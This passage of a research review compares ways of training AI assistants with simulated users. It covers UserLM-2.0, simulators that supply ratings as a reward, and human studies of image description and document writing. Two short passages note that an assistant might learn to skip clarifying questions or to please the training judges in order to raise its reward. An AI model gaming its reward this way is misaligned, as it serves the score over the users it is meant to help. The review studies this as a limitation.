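| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| People | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

This is a large improvement, but fooling one detector in three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human. Before reinforcement learning, the same kind of detector gave 25.3%. The share of valid conversations falls from 91% for goals with one piece of information to 13% for goals with seven. M R and colleagues hide about eight details on average, so their task would be near the limit of what UserLM-2.0 can handle. Gul and colleagues tested UserLM-2.0 with a single assistant model and did not use it to train an assistant.

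#### Asking the simulated user for a rating

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* also trains an assistant. Before each of its messages, the fitted simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. These ratings can serve as the reward, so the training doesn't need a separate judge.

An outsider's judgement is a weak guide to what a user feels. In Meshi and colleagues' data, a language model's estimates of shoppers' satisfaction had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. Human outsiders' estimates did no better, at about 0.16, although they agreed fairly well with the model's. τ-bench's automatic reward also often differs from people's judgements. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked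 as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

The simulator's ratings still partly have this problem, because it learned them from Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses about what real users had thought. But they agreed with real users' ratings better than a role-playing simulator's did. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the correlation with those users' ratings was 0.38 for the fitted version of a 4B model and 0.24 for the role-playing version. The advantage was smaller for a 27B model (0.38 against 0.34).

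The researchers then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with different simulated users and rewards. A judge checked its answers to new requests against lists of requirements:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fitted, without ratings | Separate judge | 40.6% |
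| Fitted, with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fitted, with ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Training with any of the simulated users improved the assistant by at least 11 percentage points, and the choice between them made a difference of less than two points. Repeated tests of the same trained assistant varied by up to one point, so the ranking of the simulated users is uncertain, although according to the paper it agrees with an earlier comparison by Suh and colleagues. The fitted simulator's clearer benefit is that using its own ratings took less than half the computation of using a judge.

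The test doesn't measure clarifying questions, and the reward may not favour them. The reward is the average of the user's ratings over all turns, so if a user rates the question 2 and the right dish 5, the average is 3.5. If the same user would have rated the compromise dish 4 straight away, the assistant gets a higher reward by not asking.

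## Do the trained models work better with real people?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated users and automatic scores. But in three projects, a sizeable group of people talked to the trained assistant, and in a fourth, people only judged what it had written. Qian and colleagues also ran a preliminary study for *UserRL*, but it had only five participants, and M R and colleagues consider its protocol vulnerable to data leakage.

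### Describing a photograph

In M R and colleagues' preregistered study, each participant saw a photograph and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. The participant wrote a request, then answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, one at a time, and could stop at any point. The assistant turned the conversation into a description, which the participant never saw, and the generator made a single image from it.

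Each of the 76 participants completed six rounds, for a total of 456. They did three rounds with the untrained Qwen3-8B and three with the version trained with patient simulated users, in random order.

The researchers used an embedding model to measure how much closer the conversation brought the result to the target:

$$\text{gain} = \text{sim}(\text{final}, \text{target}) - \text{sim}(\text{initial}, \text{target}).$$

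Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The initial version is the participant's request or an image made from it. The target is the photograph or a human annotator's detailed description of it.

| What the researchers compared | Gain with untrained assistant | Gain with trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the annotator's description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
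| Image with the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Image with the annotator's description | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Text with the photograph | −0.020 | −0.010 |

The trained assistant did better on all four measures and roughly doubled the gain on three. On the fourth, the text became less similar to the photograph with both assistants, perhaps because this measure is sensitive to description length.

These differences are small. Which assistant a participant had accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the first two rows. Nobody rated how alike the pictures looked, so it is unclear whether a viewer would notice the improvement.

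The benefit was also much smaller than in simulation. With patient simulated users, training raised the text gain by 0.157 and the image gain by 0.050, compared with 0.017 and 0.007 for people. Some of this drop would occur even if the simulated user behaved exactly like a person, because a program had removed details from the simulated requests. Participants' opening requests were typically 74 words long and left less for the assistant to find out. Participants also typically answered three questions per round, while the patient simulated user answered between eight and nine on average.

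M R and colleagues adjust their main figures for the photograph and the number of questions answered, which puts the trained assistant's advantage at 0.034 for text and 0.014 for images. These figures are estimates of how much better it would do with the same number of questions. But participants chose when to stop, partly in response to the assistant, so rounds of equal length may differ in other ways. The unadjusted figures are therefore a safer guide to the overall effect. The trained assistant had a clear advantage when participants answered three to five questions, but there was no significant difference when they answered none or one, which fits the explanation that the questions caused the advantage.

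### Fewer questions, but longer ones

The trained assistant also changed how much work participants did:

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens the model wrote, including private reasoning | 5,563 | 2,698 |

With the trained assistant, participants answered about two fewer questions and finished a minute and a half sooner, even though its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. Rounds with the same number of questions took almost exactly the same time with either assistant, so the time saving came from answering fewer questions. Longer questions and answers would normally take more time, but the trained assistant did less private reasoning, which may have made up for this by shortening the wait for each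 question.

The untrained assistant tended to ask yes-or-no questions or questions about one property, such as the colour of some lanterns. The trained assistant more often asked what the background or foreground should include. Real people don't have to follow the simulated user's one-detail rule, so these broader questions may work better with them than in training.

M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had told the assistant enough. Participants might also have stopped because the long questions tired them. The study didn't measure how much effort participants felt the conversations took, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

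The finding that people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant also depends on a study rule that made both assistants keep asking until the participant stopped them or they reached the limit. When the untrained assistant could choose whether to ask questions in simulation, it rarely did. In ordinary use, people might therefore answer more questions with the trained assistant, and the study doesn't show whether the trained assistant would stop at a sensible point.

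### How far the photograph study goes

The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who finished the session in less than 30 minutes, but they later lowered the limit to 25 minutes because they had overestimated how long the session would take. The change affected three participants, who would account for 18 rounds, too few to explain the large difference in the number of questions. The unadjusted gains in similarity are less secure, since the differences in the first two rows of the earlier table are only about two and a half standard errors above zero.

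A more important limit is that participants could see the photograph throughout, so they could look up the answer to any question. People who are still deciding what they want cannot do this. The researchers also told participants that a bonus depended on how closely the images matched, although everyone eventually received it. Ordinary users don't have this incentive to keep answering.

The study compared the trained model only with the same model before training. A larger model, or the same one with better instructions, might ask equally good questions. Both assistants also asked questions, so the study doesn't measure what people gain from being asked at all. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment on that gain, in which only some participants get clarifying questions before a prewritten response, but it doesn't involve a trained model.

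### Writing documents

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained CollabLLM. Participants first answered a few questions about their topic to form a rough idea of what they wanted. They then talked to the assistant for at least eight turns and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

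With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% with the untrained model. The shares who rated it at least good were 91.4% and 88.5%, respectively. The paper reports 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. Participants also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the version instructed to ask questions.

The last comparison suggests that training did more than make the model ask questions. One participant complained that the version with instructions asked "the same questions over and over". Someone else said CollabLLM also made them repeat information they had already given. Another participant praised CollabLLM for bringing up things they had never thought of, a benefit that a simulated user with a complete goal can't get.

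Participants rated their own documents, so an enjoyable conversation could have raised their ratings. This is more likely because CollabLLM's reward included a judge's score for how engaging the model was. The time savings don't depend on participants' ratings.

### Judging the output without a conversation

Huang and colleagues also report human ratings, but their three annotators never talked to the assistant. They saw 30 pairs of outputs, one from the trained Qwen-2.5-7B and one from OpenAI's o3-mini, and chose the one they preferred:

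| | Preferred the trained model | Tie | Preferred o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Outlines of the final document | 50% | 28% | 22% |

According to the paper's abstract, annotators favoured the trained model's questions by 42% and its outlines by 28%. These figures are the differences between the first and last columns, not the shares of comparisons the model won.

The annotators judged how helpful each question would be in a brainstorming session and had instructions to prefer questions that sparked new ideas over those that clarified surface details. A question can do well on this test even if it is hard to answer. For the maths plan, one of the trained model's questions begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which sounds like something a teacher would ask the assistant. The simulated user can answer it from its instructions, but a real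 teacher might not be able to.

The outline ratings come closer to measuring the final result, because the annotators compared the outlines with requirements that the assistant hadn't seen. However, the outlines still came from conversations with a simulated user. The comparison with o3-mini also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from training, because the annotators didn't rate the untrained Qwen model.

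### Changing only the simulated user

A follow-up to CollabLLM's study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit from training with one kind of simulated user but not with another. The researchers trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user, and kept the starting model, training algorithm and judges the same.

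Their basic role-playing user, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, was given instructions adapted from Wu and colleagues and a summary of what a real person had wanted. It wrote every message itself. A second version began with the real person's opening message. A third did too, but also played a randomly chosen kind of user, such as one who was impatient or made many typing errors. The fitted user also began with a real opening message, but the researchers had trained it on about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models to write the later messages.

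The reward measured general response quality. Two judges, who could see the summary of the user's intent, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant addressed that intent and how useful and clear it was. The scoring instructions didn't mention clarifying questions, so asking one could raise the score only by improving the conversation as a whole.

The researchers then recruited 283 people for the same three kinds of writing task that Wu and colleagues had used. Each participant talked to two assistants at once for at least five turns. At every turn they saw both replies side by side, chose one and continued from it. A tie counts as half a win:

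| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted user, against trained with the basic role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user made no clear difference to people, although the interval includes a small benefit or harm. Training with the fitted user brought a moderate improvement. Participants tended to find the resulting assistant more personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. They liked how thorough the assistant trained with the role-playing user was, but often found it stiff. In the explanations quoted in the paper, no participant mentions a clarifying question.

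#### Real opening messages also help

The fitted user differed from the basic role-playing user both in being fitted and in starting with real messages. Results on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, help to separate the effects of these two differences. Each assistant writes only the last reply, and three judges not used in training check it against a list of requirements.

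| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-playing user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing user, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing user, real opening message and varied characters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted user | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulated user | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The fitted user beats the basic role-playing user by 7.9 percentage points, and using real opening messages alone gains 3.0 points. Some of what people noticed may therefore have come from the opening messages. Suh and colleagues didn't test either of the better role-playing versions with people.

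To train the assistant in the last row, the researchers had the model write one reply at a time to real conversations and scored each reply by itself. This assistant did about as well as the one trained with the fitted user. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation, and its scores can't reflect whether an earlier question would have led to a better conversation. The result still leaves open how much the simulated conversations added to the benefit of training on real messages.

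The fitted user's advantage over the basic role-playing user was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant for maths or coding. The human study used only writing tasks, where the choice of simulated user seems to matter most.

#### Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't met in training. One of these was a second fitted user, based on later conversations with other models. The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the combinations:

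| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-playing user | Trained with role-playing user with varied characters | Trained with fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with varied characters | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

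The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy. Within each row, the assistant trained with the fitted user scored highest. Its lead was negligible when tested with the basic role-playing user, but at least six points with the second fitted user. Testing only with the basic role-playing user would therefore have missed most of the difference. In longer conversations with the first fitted user, this assistant's lead over one trained with a role-playing user also grew from turn to turn.

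Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a practical substitute for studies with people. The tests correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. But they also showed a 12-point gain over the untrained assistant for the one trained with the basic role-playing user, even with the unfamiliar second fitted user, while people saw no clear improvement. The judges used in the tests had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may partly have learned to give responses those judges score highly.

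#### Larger simulated users

Using a more capable model to role-play the user didn't clearly produce a better assistant. In the version with varied characters, the assistant trained with Qwen2.5-14B as the user met 57.7% of the WildBench requirements. Those trained with the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B met 57.5% and 59.2%, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Fitted users did improve with size. Assistants trained with the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. The larger versions also predicted real users' messages more accurately. Suh and colleagues suggest that a bigger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a bigger fitted model learns more from the same human data. They trained only one 3 billion parameter assistant with each of these users, so chance could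 explain some of the smaller differences. They didn't repeat this comparison with real people.

### Why did role-playing users work in some studies?

M R and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also trained with role-playing users, and their assistants did better with people. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | M R and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
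| Size of assistant | 8B | 8B | 3B |
| Role-playing user | Answers only specific questions | Starts out vague | Starts out vague |
| Reward | Hidden details recovered | Match with a target, brevity and engagement | General helpfulness |
| Task for people | Describe a visible photograph | Write a document | Write a document |
| Measure | Similarity to the photograph | Ratings after the conversation | Choice between replies at each turn |

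No study varies these features together, so any explanation of the different results is a hypothesis.

The reward may help explain why some trained assistants work better with real people. M R and colleagues don't reward their assistant for better prose. An assistant trained on a general helpfulness score can improve its score by writing longer or neater answers, so it has less need to learn about the user. A reward based on known missing details might therefore teach an assistant to ask useful questions even if the simulated user is unrealistic. But improvement doesn't always require such a reward. Suh and colleagues used a general reward with a fitted simulated user, and people preferred the resulting assistant.

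A strict simulated user could also help, but strictness doesn't explain the difference between the two writing studies, because Suh and colleagues copied the instruction for the simulated user to start with vague demands and let the assistant ask for clarification. Withholding information may only teach an assistant to ask questions if failing to get that information lowers its reward. A judge of general helpfulness might still give a high score to a competent essay that isn't what the user wanted.

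The task may matter because people in the photograph study, like the simulated user, had a complete target to consult, so an unrealistic simulation may have done less harm. Writers are more likely to change their minds as they read a draft. This can't be the whole explanation either, because participants in both writing studies worked on the same kinds of document.

The two successful role-playing studies used 8B assistants. A 3B model may be less able to ask a good question or use the reply, or may pick up more of a simulated user's quirks. Suh and colleagues' 3B assistant did learn something that people valued when it trained with the fitted user, so it wasn't simply too small to benefit from this kind of training. They also trained a 1.5B assistant, but nothing larger than 3B.

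The way people judged the assistants could also have affected the results. In Suh and colleagues' study, people compared the assistants' responses on the same turn, so a clarifying question might be judged against a finished draft. Questions have the same disadvantage in ordinary preference training. The other two studies measured the final result or asked for ratings after the conversation, when a useful question could already have improved the assistant's work. To separate these explanations, researchers could train 3B and 8B assistants with both kinds of reward and both kinds of simulated user, then have people complete whole conversations with each.
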